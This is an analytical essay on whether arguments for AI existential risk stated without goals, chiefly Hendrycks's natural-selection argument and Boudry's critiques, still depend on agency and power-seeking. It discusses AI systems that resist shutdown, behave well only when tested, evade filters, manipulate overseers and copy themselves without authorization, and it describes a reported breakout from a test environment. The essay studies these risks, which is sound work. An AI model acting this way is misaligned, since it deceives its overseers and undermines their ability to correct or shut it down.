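# Whether arguments for AI risk stated without goals still depend on agency and power

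## The standard argument and the notions that goal-free versions leave out

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will kill everyone, or leave humanity permanently unable to shape its own future. The best-known argument for taking this seriously depends on agency and power. According to this argument, people will build very capable systems with goals. Power over people and resources helps with almost any goal, so these systems will try to get it and will be good at getting it.

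Critics contest both notions, and some writers have proposed *goal-free versions* of the case for AI catastrophe, whose premises do not ascribe goals or power-seeking to any AI. Whether these versions avoid goals or reintroduce them under another name depends partly on what the original argument needed goals for.

### Six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2021), a leading formulation of the argument, discusses systems that combine three properties. *Advanced capability* means that a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. *Agentic planning* means that it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. *Strategic awareness* means that this model is good enough to show the effects of gaining or keeping power.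 Such a system could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off.

His argument, in plainer words than his own, runs as follows.

1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so, and that still look attractive to deploy.
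4. Some deployed systems will meet situations in which they do seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, and on a large scale (say, more than $1 trillion of damage in total).
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers practically all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

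Each premise's probability is conditional on the earlier premises, so the probabilities multiply. In 2021 Carlsmith put premise 1 at about 65% and all six premises together at about 5%, which implies roughly 8% for the other five together, given premise 1. He called the estimate highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10%.

Plenty of technology does harm without having goals, but Carlsmith argues that a system with power-seeking goals would be harder to contain. He compares AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and hard to stop from spreading, but which isn't *trying* to spread. A power-seeking system would be trying, perhaps with more intelligence than the people who want to contain it. A system that doesn't seek power may still cause a lot of harm, but only with the power it already has, and it won't resist when somebody intervenes.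 He therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem with such a system before it reached an existential scale.

In the standard argument, agency explains why nobody fixes the problem in time, so an argument that drops agency needs another explanation. Carlsmith notes in a footnote that one can talk directly about AI systems that cause catastrophes, without mentioning objectives, but that one then needs a reason to expect such behaviour. He thinks the strongest reason is still something like *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that power and self-preservation help with almost any final goal, so most agents will pursue them.

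### A shorter outline

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, condensed the case further to list its gaps. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace 2022; "x-risk" is short for existential risk) outlines it in three steps. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed. If they build goal-directed ones, the outcomes those systems want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

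Power is among the reasons for the three steps, but the steps themselves don't use the word, so someone who read only the steps might miss it. In Grace's account, harmless goals are hard to find partly because most goals give a system an incentive to control everything, and the future goes badly because the systems either destroy humanity quickly or gain power and resources until they control what happens.

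In 2024 Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart published a revised outline, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*. Its opening premise is weaker, requiring only that *some* superhuman systems be goal-directed. It also uses a weaker definition of goal-directed, which is that a system systematically chooses actions that make some states of the world more likely than others. This definition explicitly includes humans, despite their inconsistent preferences.

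That makes the opening premise easier to accept but harder to use. AI Impacts itself raises the case of horses, which are weakly agentic and economically valuable but not zealous about anything. The next step of the outline seems to require zeal. A system whose goals differ a little from human goals is a disaster if it pursues them everywhere and without limit, but mostly a nuisance if it pursues them the way a horse does. So the doubtful part of the argument has moved from the opening premise to the step about bad goals.

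### What critics dispute

Grace's main complaint about agency is that the word covers several different things. Customers will pay for one kind of goal-directedness, machine-learning training may produce another, and coherence arguments, which concern the losses caused by inconsistent preferences, support a third. It is unclear whether any of these implies a drive to control the universe. She imagines an economy of AI systems that behave *like someone trying* to make Walmart profitable. They make strategic plans and forecast the market, but they don't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because that isn't the behaviour they were designed to follow. She adds that if maximizers are dangerous to their owners, buyers have a reason to choose systems that are far from being maximizers.

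Doubts about agents and objectives carry over to power, because Carlsmith defines power as, roughly, whatever helps a wide variety of agents to pursue a wide variety of objectives. Wanting power also doesn't imply taking over the world. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents reach their goals, that they will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He remarks that money would help him with many of his own goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it.

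The goal-free versions try to avoid these disputes. Some rely on *selection*, a process in which variants that differ in heritable traits spread at different rates. On this view, the AI systems that become common are the ones that get copied, regardless of what they want. Others rely on *optimization*, meaning search or adjustment that pushes the world toward a high score on some measure. The concern is that the measure leaves out things people care about. A third group uses *loss of control*, a state in which people can no longer steer. A fourth describes diffuse competition, in which firms and governments hand over one task after another to AI for ordinary reasons, until people have little influence left.

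### Weak and strong goal-directedness

Much of this dispute comes from using "goal-directed" in two senses. A system is goal-directed in the *weak sense* if it reliably reaches one kind of outcome despite disturbances, whatever goes on inside it. It is goal-directed in the *strong sense* if it represents outcomes, chooses plans based on them, and keeps the same ends across many situations. *Agent*, without qualification, means a system that is goal-directed in the strong sense.

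A thermostat is goal-directed only in the weak sense. If someone opens a window, it runs the heating until the room is back at 68 degrees, but it does nothing about a cut wire because it has no representation of the wire or the future. Grace describes a series of ever better thermostats. One also controls the windows, and one much further along upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. Somewhere in that series the weak sense turns into the strong one, with no sharp line between them.

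The moth is a less obvious case. Some moths have wing markings that resemble the eyes of a larger animal, and a bird that hesitates loses its meal. The markings deceive the bird, in a sense, but the moth doesn't plan to deceive it and needn't know it has markings. Even the weak sense fits the individual moth rather badly, because a torn wing doesn't grow its pattern back, but it fits the population better. If the local birds learn to ignore one pattern, moths with a more alarming one leave more offspring, and after enough generations the birds hesitate again.

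In *AGI safety from first principles* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), Richard Ngo (2020) distinguishes a system's *design objectives*, the things evolution or an engineer selected it to do well at, from the goals the system itself has. Insects build complex societies because they have design objectives, without having goals of their own. Ngo describes this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension", which he thinks probably also fits AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft.

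A chess program such as AlphaZero satisfies the strong sense, but only on the board, since it has no ends elsewhere. It searches through possible moves and picks the line with the best expected result. Carlsmith counts it as an agentic planner, while he rules out thermostats, forest fires and balls that roll down hills. He denies strategic awareness to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, because its model of the world covers only the board, so it cannot consider that somebody might unplug it. Time limits matter too. Grace points out that someone who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of them shouldn't spend the time accruing resources to invest in better chess-playing.

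A planner with long-range aims might be an AI that runs a company and is meant to raise its revenue over twenty years. It represents outcomes far beyond any single task, and it keeps the same aim when the market or the law changes. Money, computing power and its own continued operation would all help it achieve that aim. Of the four cases, this is the only one to which instrumental convergence fully applies. The strong sense is therefore not sufficient for danger, since the chess program also has it within the game. The system's ends must also extend far enough for power to be useful.

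The strong sense is somewhat stricter than what Carlsmith asks for. He does not require a planner to have long-term objectives, keep the same objectives across circumstances, maximize expected utility, or plan all the time. An objection that applies only to single-minded maximizers therefore does not directly challenge his premises, although a planner with short-term or shifting objectives might not carry a takeover through.

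### Prediction and separate abilities

Dennett's *intentional stance* offers a criterion, based on prediction, for telling which things are agents. To take the stance toward a thing is to treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and to predict that it will do what such an agent would do. If this works reliably for a wide range of behaviour, the thing is an intentional system, and on Dennett's view that is all it takes to really have beliefs and desires. The stance adds little for a thermostat, whose wiring is simple enough to understand directly. It is much more useful for a chess program, because hardly anybody could follow the calculations, but anybody who knows the rules can predict that the program will take an undefended queen.

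Carlsmith adopts a similar standard, requiring only that a system do something close enough to planning that one can predict its behaviour on that basis. Failed predictions would therefore damage his argument, but the familiar remark that a machine doesn't *really* want anything does not. Grace describes a machine that reliably tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules. In that house, "it wants the place tidy" predicts its movements very well. If someone moved it to an unfamiliar house, or locked the cupboard where the plates go, one shouldn't expect it to find another way. The company-running planner would find another way, and so would the chess program, on the board. The ability to find new routes to the same outcome seems to be the practical difference between the two senses, and it also determines how hard the system is to stop.

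Ngo thinks the intentional stance is of limited help with future AI. It works only if one already knows roughly which goals a thing is likely to have. People know this about animals and about artefacts, but not about a neural network with a trillion parameters. Utility functions fare no better in his view, because practically any behaviour maximizes *some* utility function. He proposes to look at the system's cognition and to treat agency as a set of separate abilities:

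- self-awareness, or understanding that it is part of the world and affects it;
- planning, or considering many possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones;
- consequentialism, or choosing among plans by the value of their outcomes;
- scale, or sensitivity to effects that are distant in space and time;
- coherence, or internal unity behind the plan it judges best;
- flexibility, or adapting the plan when circumstances change.

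All six come in degrees, and a system may have a lot of one and little of another. A calculator probably has none. A navigation program that reroutes drivers around traffic is consequentialist to a limited extent. A very good model of physics might lack self-awareness because it does not represent itself. Ngo calls the list a starting point. He doubts that intelligence alone produces these abilities, and expects them only where training selects for them. He also gives two reasons to think training will: agents that strategise over long periods do better in complex environments, and buyers will find them more useful.

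The list helps in examining arguments because it replaces the vague question of whether an argument needs an agent with narrower ones, such as whether it needs self-awareness or planning. An AI needs some of both to foresee a shutdown and take steps to avoid it, but it needs neither to undercut a competitor's prices, since a fixed rule can do that.

### Agents in the story, and agents that aim at its end

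These debates often conflate the claim that a scenario contains agents with the claim that some agent in it aims at the harm, or at power. Ngo gives a good historical example in which only the first claim is true. Humans could conquer the planet without anybody strategising over centuries, because it was enough for many individuals to expand their influence a little, by inventing a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further afield. All of those people were agents, but none of them planned what would happen to other species, such as the mammoths.

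Ngo distinguishes AI systems that pursue power as a means, those that pursue it for its own sake, and those that gain it without aiming at it, perhaps because people hand it to them. His example of the third kind is a program that plays the stock market extremely well without understanding how this affects society. He treats that possibility as largely outside the scope of his discussion, and most goal-free arguments can be read as attempts to develop it.

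Keeping these claims separate prevents bad objections on both sides. A critic might point out that a story about diffuse competition is full of firms, officials and AI workers with goals. That is true, but it doesn't refute the story, which may not need any of them to aim at power over humanity. Replying that nobody intended the outcome doesn't settle matters either, because the story may still need AI systems that plan competently for months on behalf of their employers. Those systems are agents in the strong sense even if none of them wants control. Aiming at power is also different from aiming at harm. The systems in Carlsmith's argument want power as a means to something else, and people lose out because they are in the way.

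Carlsmith counts nations, corporations and similar groups as human actors so long as human agents are a central part of them. By that rule, a goal-free argument can appeal to the greed of ordinary firms, since it leaves out only the goals of AI systems. But if a firm's managers and staff are all AI systems, and it pursues profit by working around every obstacle that people put up, calling it a firm does little to remove the AI's goal from the argument.

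### Looking under the other cups

In *Shell games*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as tsvibt (2022), suspects that some plans for making AI safe hide agency. The proposer describes each part as too weak to affect the world much, yet expects the whole to transform it. The title refers to the game in which the ball is always under a different cup from the one the onlooker is watching. Benson-Tilsen illustrates the problem with an argument with the inventor of a perpetual-motion wheel. The inventor says that the weights on one side are lifted by the weights on the other, which pull harder because they extend further from the centre, and that the wheel's momentum extends them. When told that this takes energy, the inventor changes the design and the questions start again. No answer sounds absurd by itself, but none identifies a source for the energy.

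Jan Kulveit met the same pattern when he defended his own goal-free argument. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit (2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people mostly because they need people, and will serve them less well once human thinking is no longer useful. When he says that automation may take away people's economic power, someone answers that the state will redistribute the gains. When he explains why a state that depends less on its citizens' labour and taxes may care less about them, the answer is that culture and democratic institutions will prevent that. When he raises doubts about culture, the proposed solution is economic again. He concedes that each reply is reasonable on its own, but the same loss of reliance on humans affects all three systems at once.

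Both authors make this charge against people who think things will be fine, but arguments for risk deserve the same scrutiny. An author could explain how the danger begins without giving any AI a goal, and then, when asked why people don't just switch the system off, answer that it would resist. A reader can catch this by checking the premises and definitions for the notion of a goal, or of seeking power, under any name ("drive", "pressure", "adversary" and "influence" are all worth a second look). The reader can then take that notion in its weak sense, see whether the conclusion still follows, and, if it doesn't, ask what supports the strong sense.

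The notion is *removed* if the conclusion follows without it. A leaking reactor can poison a valley, for example, and the explanation involves no goal. The notion is *weakened* if the conclusion needs only the weak sense. In an epidemic, the virus population keeps reaching new hosts despite quarantines and vaccines, even though no virus plans anything. Carlsmith mentions pathogens as a closer analogy to power-seeking AI than contamination, but they still lack the relevant agency. The notion is *moved* if the argument still needs the strong sense in another premise or in a definition. The 2024 outline from AI Impacts, for example, starts from a definition that horses nearly meet, but its argument about bad goals needs something much more zealous.

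An argument that uses the weak sense must still reach the same conclusion. It is easy to establish a moderate harm, such as the poisoning of a valley, and then proceed as if one had established a catastrophe such as extinction. Thorstad finds this type of fault, which he calls premise shifting, in several mathematical results about power-seeking. They show, for instance, that certain agents will tend to avoid shutdown or keep their options open, but no detailed argument connects this to permanent human disempowerment.

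An argument that gets the verdict "moved" may still be sound, because its strong premise may be true and well supported, but it isn't goal-free. It may also be unreasonable to demand that an argument identify exactly which component has the goal. Benson-Tilsen allows that a sound idea may have no fixed answer to such questions, much as different beams can bear a building's load depending on where people put the furniture. Carlsmith likewise allows that a planner may consist of many interacting parts that do not plan. So if a group of simple programs together kept finding new ways around each attempt to stop it, the group would come close to being an agent by Carlsmith's predictive standard, and the argument would not be goal-free just because each program is as simple as a thermostat.

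## The argument from natural selection among AI systems

Eye-like markings spread among moths because birds hesitate to attack moths that have them. This happens without any moth wanting it. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety reasons about AI in a similar way. He thinks people can predict some traits of future AI systems without knowing how engineers will build them, just as biologists worked out evolution long before anyone knew about DNA.

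1. AI systems vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread faster than others. That is enough for natural selection to act on them.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and the circumstances that make altruism pay among animals will mostly not hold between AI systems and people.
3. Competition between companies and between states will make this selection strong, and will weaken the measures people take against it.
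4. AI systems will come to outperform people at practically every task.
5. So the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, and people may lose control of their future.

The argument has no premise that an AI wants anything. In an appendix, Hendrycks contrasts his view with the view that AI systems *intend* to disempower humanity. He thinks they can behave selfishly with or without intent.

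### Lewontin's conditions

Premise 1 rests on three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Natural selection acts on any population that meets them, whatever its members are made of.

- *Variation*: individuals differ in their traits.
- *Retention*: later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
- *Differential fitness*: some variants spread faster than others.

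Hendrycks argues that AI development meets the three conditions for natural selection, which are variation, retention and differences in fitness. He expects capability to rise gradually, producing many competent systems, adapted by their owners to different jobs, before any single one is overwhelmingly capable. Developers reuse code, data and training methods from one system in the next. Customers adopt some systems widely and abandon others.

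Retention doesn't require reproduction. Web browsers changed from Mosaic to Chrome through imitation and revision, and Microsoft gave up on Internet Explorer and now builds its browser on the technology underlying Chrome. Some recent theoretical work supports this loose reading of the conditions for natural selection. The simulations in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* are meant as a proof of concept that a population can evolve by natural selection even if its members never reproduce.

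Musical genres, legal systems and car designs also meet the conditions, and Hendrycks lists them among his ten examples. Premise 1 is therefore easy to grant, but it isn't alarming by itself. Hendrycks accepts that the open question is how strong the selection will be. He thinks this depends on how fast AI systems change, how many different ones there are, and how hard their owners compete.

### "Selfish" as a description of effects

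Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it increases the spread of the individual's own information, often at the expense of others. Unlike selfishness in the ordinary sense, this doesn't require knowingly putting one's own interests first. His example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that, without any plan, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host.

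Under this broad definition, an AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless has behaved selfishly, even if it has no idea what a human is. So has an AI that helps people build more capable systems that are harder to interpret, because this reduces human oversight. Chess programs also became harder to interpret as they became more capable. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which taught itself by playing, could easily have beaten Deep Blue, but the reasons for its moves are much harder to work out.

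Selection probably did not favour opacity in this case. Hendrycks's appendix gives a stricter version of Lewontin's conditions, taken from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, which requires that a trait be part of the reason that systems with it spread more. Researchers adopted the new methods because they worked better, and the opacity came with them. People have still lost something, but calling opacity "selfish" does not help explain its spread. It would help if opaque systems also lasted longer because nobody could find the faults that would justify replacing them.

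Read purely in terms of effects, premise 2 comes close to being true by definition, since whatever spreads its own information best will spread. An obedient assistant that millions of customers like also spreads its information very effectively. The premise becomes worrying only if the winners spread *at people's expense*, so Hendrycks needs reasons to expect that. He offers several:

- An AI with the instruction "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the instruction "don't break the law", so it will sometimes do better, and it will never have to do worse.
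- If one AI is easy to deactivate and another is so tightly built into daily operations that removing it would be a nuisance, people will more often deactivate the easy one.
- Training rewards a model for statements that its human judges believe, which may not be the true ones.

None of these requires the AI to have a plan. Hendrycks also denies that selfishness always leads to power-seeking or self-preservation. A worker bee dies defending relatives that share its genes, and an individual that hoards resources may leave fewer descendants than one that spends them on offspring. Selection therefore favours power-seeking only where power helps a variant spread.

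Animals mostly show altruism toward relatives and toward others who can return the favour. Hendrycks doesn't expect either kind to protect people, because an AI has more in common with other AI systems than with humans, and once it outperforms people at everything, it has little to gain from their help.

### The same variant under two regimes

A simple calculation shows what these premises do and do not establish. Suppose many companies run copies of one AI system, and 1% of the copies resist shutdown. This may only mean that they have spread their work across so many of a company's files that switching them off breaks things. Each round, companies renew, replace or copy what they have, and the number of resistant copies grows 10% faster than the number of ordinary ones.

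At the start there is one resistant copy for every 99 ordinary ones. Each round multiplies that ratio by 1.1, so after *t* rounds it is 1.1^*t* / 99. It passes 1 in round 49, when resistant copies make up about 52% of the total. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites to show that selection is not specific to biology, gives the same result step by step and has no term for what any copy wants. If copies resemble their originals perfectly, the change in a trait's average equals the trait's covariance with fitness, divided by average fitness. With resistance counted as 1 and its absence as 0, the covariance in the first round is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.00099 and average fitness is 1.001, so the resistant share rises from 1% to about 1.1%.

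Suppose developers dislike the trait, so they find and delete 15% of the resistant copies each round. The growth factor becomes 1.1 × 0.85 = 0.935. The variant loses half its share roughly every ten rounds, and by round 49 it makes up about 0.04% of the copies. Deleting more than about 9% of the resistant copies each round would eventually eliminate the variant.

Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, because the copies vary, resemble their originals, and spread at different rates. But the resistant variant takes over in one case and disappears in the other, because somebody is selecting against it. So we can't predict which traits will spread just from knowing that natural selection acts on AI systems. We also need to know who does the selecting, what they select for, and how well they can detect it.

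### Domesticated and feral

In *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that this tells us much. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of *Darwinian spaces*, in which evolving populations lie at different distances from the textbook case along several dimensions. In the textbook case, offspring inherit from a few parents, variations are small, and nobody directs the process. By contrast, features pass freely between AI lineages, engineers sometimes redesign a system from scratch, and it isn't clear whether mutations would come from copying errors or from deliberate changes.

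Boudry and Friederich consider direction by intelligent agents the most important dimension of selection. A dog breeder also carries out selection in Lewontin's sense, but breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, largely because people kill dogs that attack humans or keep them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich call a population *domesticated* if people control its reproduction and *feral* if it has regained control. By this standard AI systems are domesticated, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since an army could breed a lethal weapon just as people have bred fighting dogs.

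Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through. He defines it so broadly that it includes breeding, but his evidence that it produces selfishness comes mainly from blind selection in the wild, in animals such as flukes and lions. Someone could similarly say that cocker spaniels' genes manipulate people into copying them by growing floppy ears. Boudry and Friederich don't think this description is strictly wrong, but they consider it gratuitous because everybody already knows why people breed spaniels.

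Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection. He drops the distinction between natural and artificial selection because, he argues, people "in control" often have little choice. A company selects whatever keeps it competitive, even if its managers would have preferred a safer system. This is a better reply than the biological analogies. In the calculation above, developers lose nothing by culling 15% of the resistant copies. If those copies were also the more useful ones, a company that deleted them might lose business to one that didn't.

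Boudry and Friederich respond with historical cases in which competition improved safety. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and Pan Am's failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, contrary to early predictions. These cases refute the claim that competition always erodes safety, but passengers notice crashes and can choose another airline, and regulators know which reactor failures to look for. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has many more uses, and so many more ways to go wrong, and that its workings are opaque. They reply that farmers bred crops for millennia without understanding inheritance, though they mention that this sometimes made potatoes poisonous. Premise 3 is therefore likely to hold for harms that buyers and regulators can't see, and less likely to hold for others.

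A further dispute concerns AI systems that recognize when people are testing them. Hendrycks compares them to Volkswagen's cars, which carried software that lowered their emissions during official tests. If a few AI systems behave well only under observation, people are less likely to shut them down, and the trait spreads. Boudry and Friederich object that an AI must already have selfish motives in order to hide them, so the explanation risks being circular. This is a fair objection to a story about scheming, but the selection story needs only a rare variant that happens to do better in tests than in use. The variant needs no motive, just as Volkswagen's software had none, although the engineers who wrote it did.

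The argument does need such variants to accumulate over many generations without anybody noticing and responding. Boudry and Friederich say they know of no compelling reason to expect this. They agree with Hendrycks, however, that if AI systems went feral and competed for computing power and money over many generations, the result would probably include systems that strive for dominance and resist being switched off.

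### Evolvable AI

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that the feral case may not be far off. They write about *evolvable AI*, meaning AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. The part of their abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* lists developments that push in this direction, including evolutionary search over prompts and models, and agents that reward and deploy themselves.

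The paper distinguishes a *breeder* scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an *ecosystem* scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a response to the paper, Boudry points out that this is nearly his own distinction between domesticated and feral.

Tierra is an example of the ecosystem scenario confined to a simulation. Its programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and some have evolved into parasites, and parasites of parasites, that nobody set out to breed. The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, tests that version, and repeats. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see such systems as edging toward the ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that people chose the tests, which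 are fixing software bugs and solving coding exercises, and that the scores largely determine which agents have descendants. He seems right about who sets the criteria. However, the agents also get better at rewriting agents, so people direct the selection but do less and less of the design.

The paper's more original point is that even in the breeder scenario, successful selection by criteria people chose could erode human control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, farmers have selected for traits that don't affect farmers' control over the animals' reproduction. Breeding cows for milk, for example, has not made them better at escaping. AI developers, however, select for cognitive ability, which is what lets people control cows.

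Boudry answers that programmers have been making chess computers stronger for decades without losing control of them. This is a weak counterexample because chess programs can only play chess, while Müller, Steels and Szathmáry worry about general ability, including the ability to understand tests and the people who run them. Boudry makes a stronger point when he adds that greater ability doesn't by itself give a system an incentive to escape.

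The paper also argues that imperfect control selects for ways around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. In the earlier calculation, developers delete 15% of the resistant copies each round, and the variant dies out. Suppose one copy in ten thousand is resistant in a way that the usual checks mostly miss, so that developers catch only 5% of these each round. The growth factor is 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045, and this hidden variant passes half of all copies after about 210 rounds. Deleting the variant that developers could detect has not stopped the hidden one from spreading. This takes about 210 years if a round is a yearly contract, but three and a half hours if copies renew themselves every minute. Developers who noticed in time could reverse the trend by improving their checks enough to catch 10% of the hidden copies each round.

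Much also depends on how many people do the culling. When anyone can download and modify a model, users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread, and some of them want versions that evade filters. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Medieval farmers had no central programme either, and their varied aims led them to breed different kinds of dogs, which makes it less likely that one dangerous type will dominate everywhere. That is a good reason to doubt convergence, but it doesn't ensure that enough resistant copies are deleted to stop them spreading. If only half the copies are subject to the 15% deletion and copies move freely between owners, the average loss falls to 7.5%, the growth factor is 1.0175, and the original resistant variant takes over after about 265 rounds. This can happen even if no owner prefers resistance, as long as enough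 of them tolerate it.

PNAS published a short version of Boudry's criticisms as a commentary, together with a reply by the three authors that is dated 2 July 2026. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be very dangerous, but called their view of how close it is overstated. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, make three main points:

- Breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, and behavioural tests are bad at finding rare but catastrophic failures.
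- AI systems have already replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and have copied themselves without authorization by exploiting weaknesses in other computers.
- When the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, regulators shouldn't wait for certainty.

The evidence on replication is the most concrete part of the reply, but it supports only a limited conclusion. The authors say that this ability did not come from evolution, and that it only makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible. For open-ended evolution, the copies would also have to vary in heritable ways and survive outside human control for many generations. Still, the ability matters to Boudry's argument, because domestication is secure by default only if AI systems need human help to reproduce. A system that can copy itself remains domesticated only as long as the barriers around it hold.

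Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and both sides regard blind evolution as dangerous, so in practice they disagree mostly about how near the danger is. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) note that regulators have no measurable way to settle that question. Rana and Singh propose assessing the whole system around a model to determine when the system has become evolvable enough to need special controls.

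### Two meanings of "goal"

After the exchange, Boudry extended his criticism beyond evolution. In *What Does AI Want?*, he claims that almost all scenarios of AI domination "smuggle in" the assumption that AI systems will be autonomous agents with unitary goals. He blames the word "goal", which he thinks covers two very different things. An evolved creature has a bundle of drives that hold in every context, along with some sense of itself and a strong urge to survive. The "goals" that engineers program into a machine are narrow, short-sighted targets that vary with the context. A language model does nothing until someone prompts it.

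Boudry's two kinds of goal correspond only partly to the strong and weak senses of goal-directedness. The company-running AI with its twenty-year revenue target has neither kind. Its aim is broad and stable, but needn't involve a self or an instinct to survive. If the AI avoided shutdown, it would do so because a switched-off system earns no revenue. Whether to expect this is the old question of instrumental convergence, a thesis Boudry considers weak and speculative. He may be right, but his distinction between two kinds of goal doesn't show that the thesis is weak.

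The smuggling charge doesn't quite fit Hendrycks either, since he openly argues that selection will *produce* systems with bad traits. Boudry grants that blind selection could produce unitary agents with drives of their own. He says this would take "thousands of generations" in one essay and "millions of rounds" in the other, so neither figure deserves much weight.

Boudry says the word "deception" implies a *locus of interest*, something that stands to gain. The genes behind a moth's markings are one, because their future numbers depend on whether birds are fooled. He says a language model's future propagation does not depend on whether it fools anyone. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier essay, where he argued that deception reduces a model's fitness because laboratories retrain models that show it. If they do, models that mislead people undetected fare better than those that get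 caught, so propagation depends to some extent on successful deception. This feedback is weak, since companies retrain and replace whole models at long intervals.

Another dispute over the same issue began with *Plan A*, a comparatively hopeful scenario from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the bleaker *AI 2027*. Séb Krier of Google objected that it assumed AI capabilities must come in "a unitary entity with drives of its own". The group answered that people in the leading AI companies routinely speak of AI systems' motivations because such talk is "useful and predictive", and that its scenario contains many AI systems with different goals. Boudry thinks the second point misses the objection, because he takes Krier's "unitary" to mean that each AI has goals coherent enough to make it a single agent, not that there is only one AI.

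Boudry seems right about that, but the appeal to prediction deserves more credit than he gives it. It is essentially Dennett's criterion, Carlsmith relies on something similar, and it makes the dispute partly testable. Krier has pointed out that a model in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would say, and Boudry adds that the same model will profess undying love in a romance. "It continues the story" predicts more of such a model's behaviour than "it wants power" or "it loves you". A drive in the sense that *Plan A* needs would have to keep predicting the model's behaviour when the story, the task and the obstacles all change. The usefulness of ascribing motives in everyday work shows only that it predicts well in the situations where people already use it.

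A reader commenting on Boudry's essay cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In it, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and continued the attack over a weekend without human help. They found new routes past obstacles, which is the practical sign of the strong sense, at least for the duration of a task. But nothing suggests that they behaved this way because their ancestors had been copied more than their rivals, so the episode supports the standard argument more than Hendrycks's.

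### What selection can do without an agent

The first part of Hendrycks's argument, that unwelcome traits can spread among AI systems, does not depend on the notion of a goal. Copying doesn't require goals, and a shutdown-resistant variant can grow from 1% of the population to a majority without representing anything.

Lasting harm needs only the weak sense. The HUN-REN summary points out that the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence. People have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox. Deception at this level is also common in nature. Some snakes look like vines, and some viruses evade the body's defences by changing their surface proteins. A population of AI programs could likewise keep evading filters, because only the versions that got through would survive. It could also acquire a kind of power. Hendrycks observes that nobody can now shut down the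 internet and redesign it to be more secure, although the internet never tried to protect itself. AI systems might become equally hard to remove because so much would depend on them. How far that could go depends on competition among the firms that rely on them, and it might stop well short of catastrophe.

In Hendrycks's takeover scenario, however, AI systems purposefully manipulate their overseers into giving them more freedom and persuade them that off-switches are a needless liability. Selection among variants that don't plan is poorly suited to producing this behavior. It can find a way past a test that has been in place for many generations, but it can't get past a new measure until some variant happens to do so, and people can invent new measures quickly. Hendrycks says people couldn't contain a highly intelligent selfish AI because it would anticipate their strategies and counteract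 them, and he borrows Carlsmith's contrast with nuclear contamination to make the point. He also writes that Darwinism becomes worrying when it acts on agents, and he distinguishes AI from car designs partly on that ground. The catastrophic conclusion therefore depends on the strong sense of agency through the description of what selection acts on, rather than through the premises about selection.

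In the same scenario, the AI systems get their goals from customers who want capable assistants, much as in Carlsmith's premise about incentives, and not from selection. Users first give them goals such as designing the next car model or planning a marketing campaign, and companies later give them vaguer, more open-ended ones. Selection then favours the assistants with the weakest scruples. This improves on the standard argument in one respect, because it gives a reason to expect harmful agents even if most developers train theirs well, but the argument still depends on AI systems having goals.

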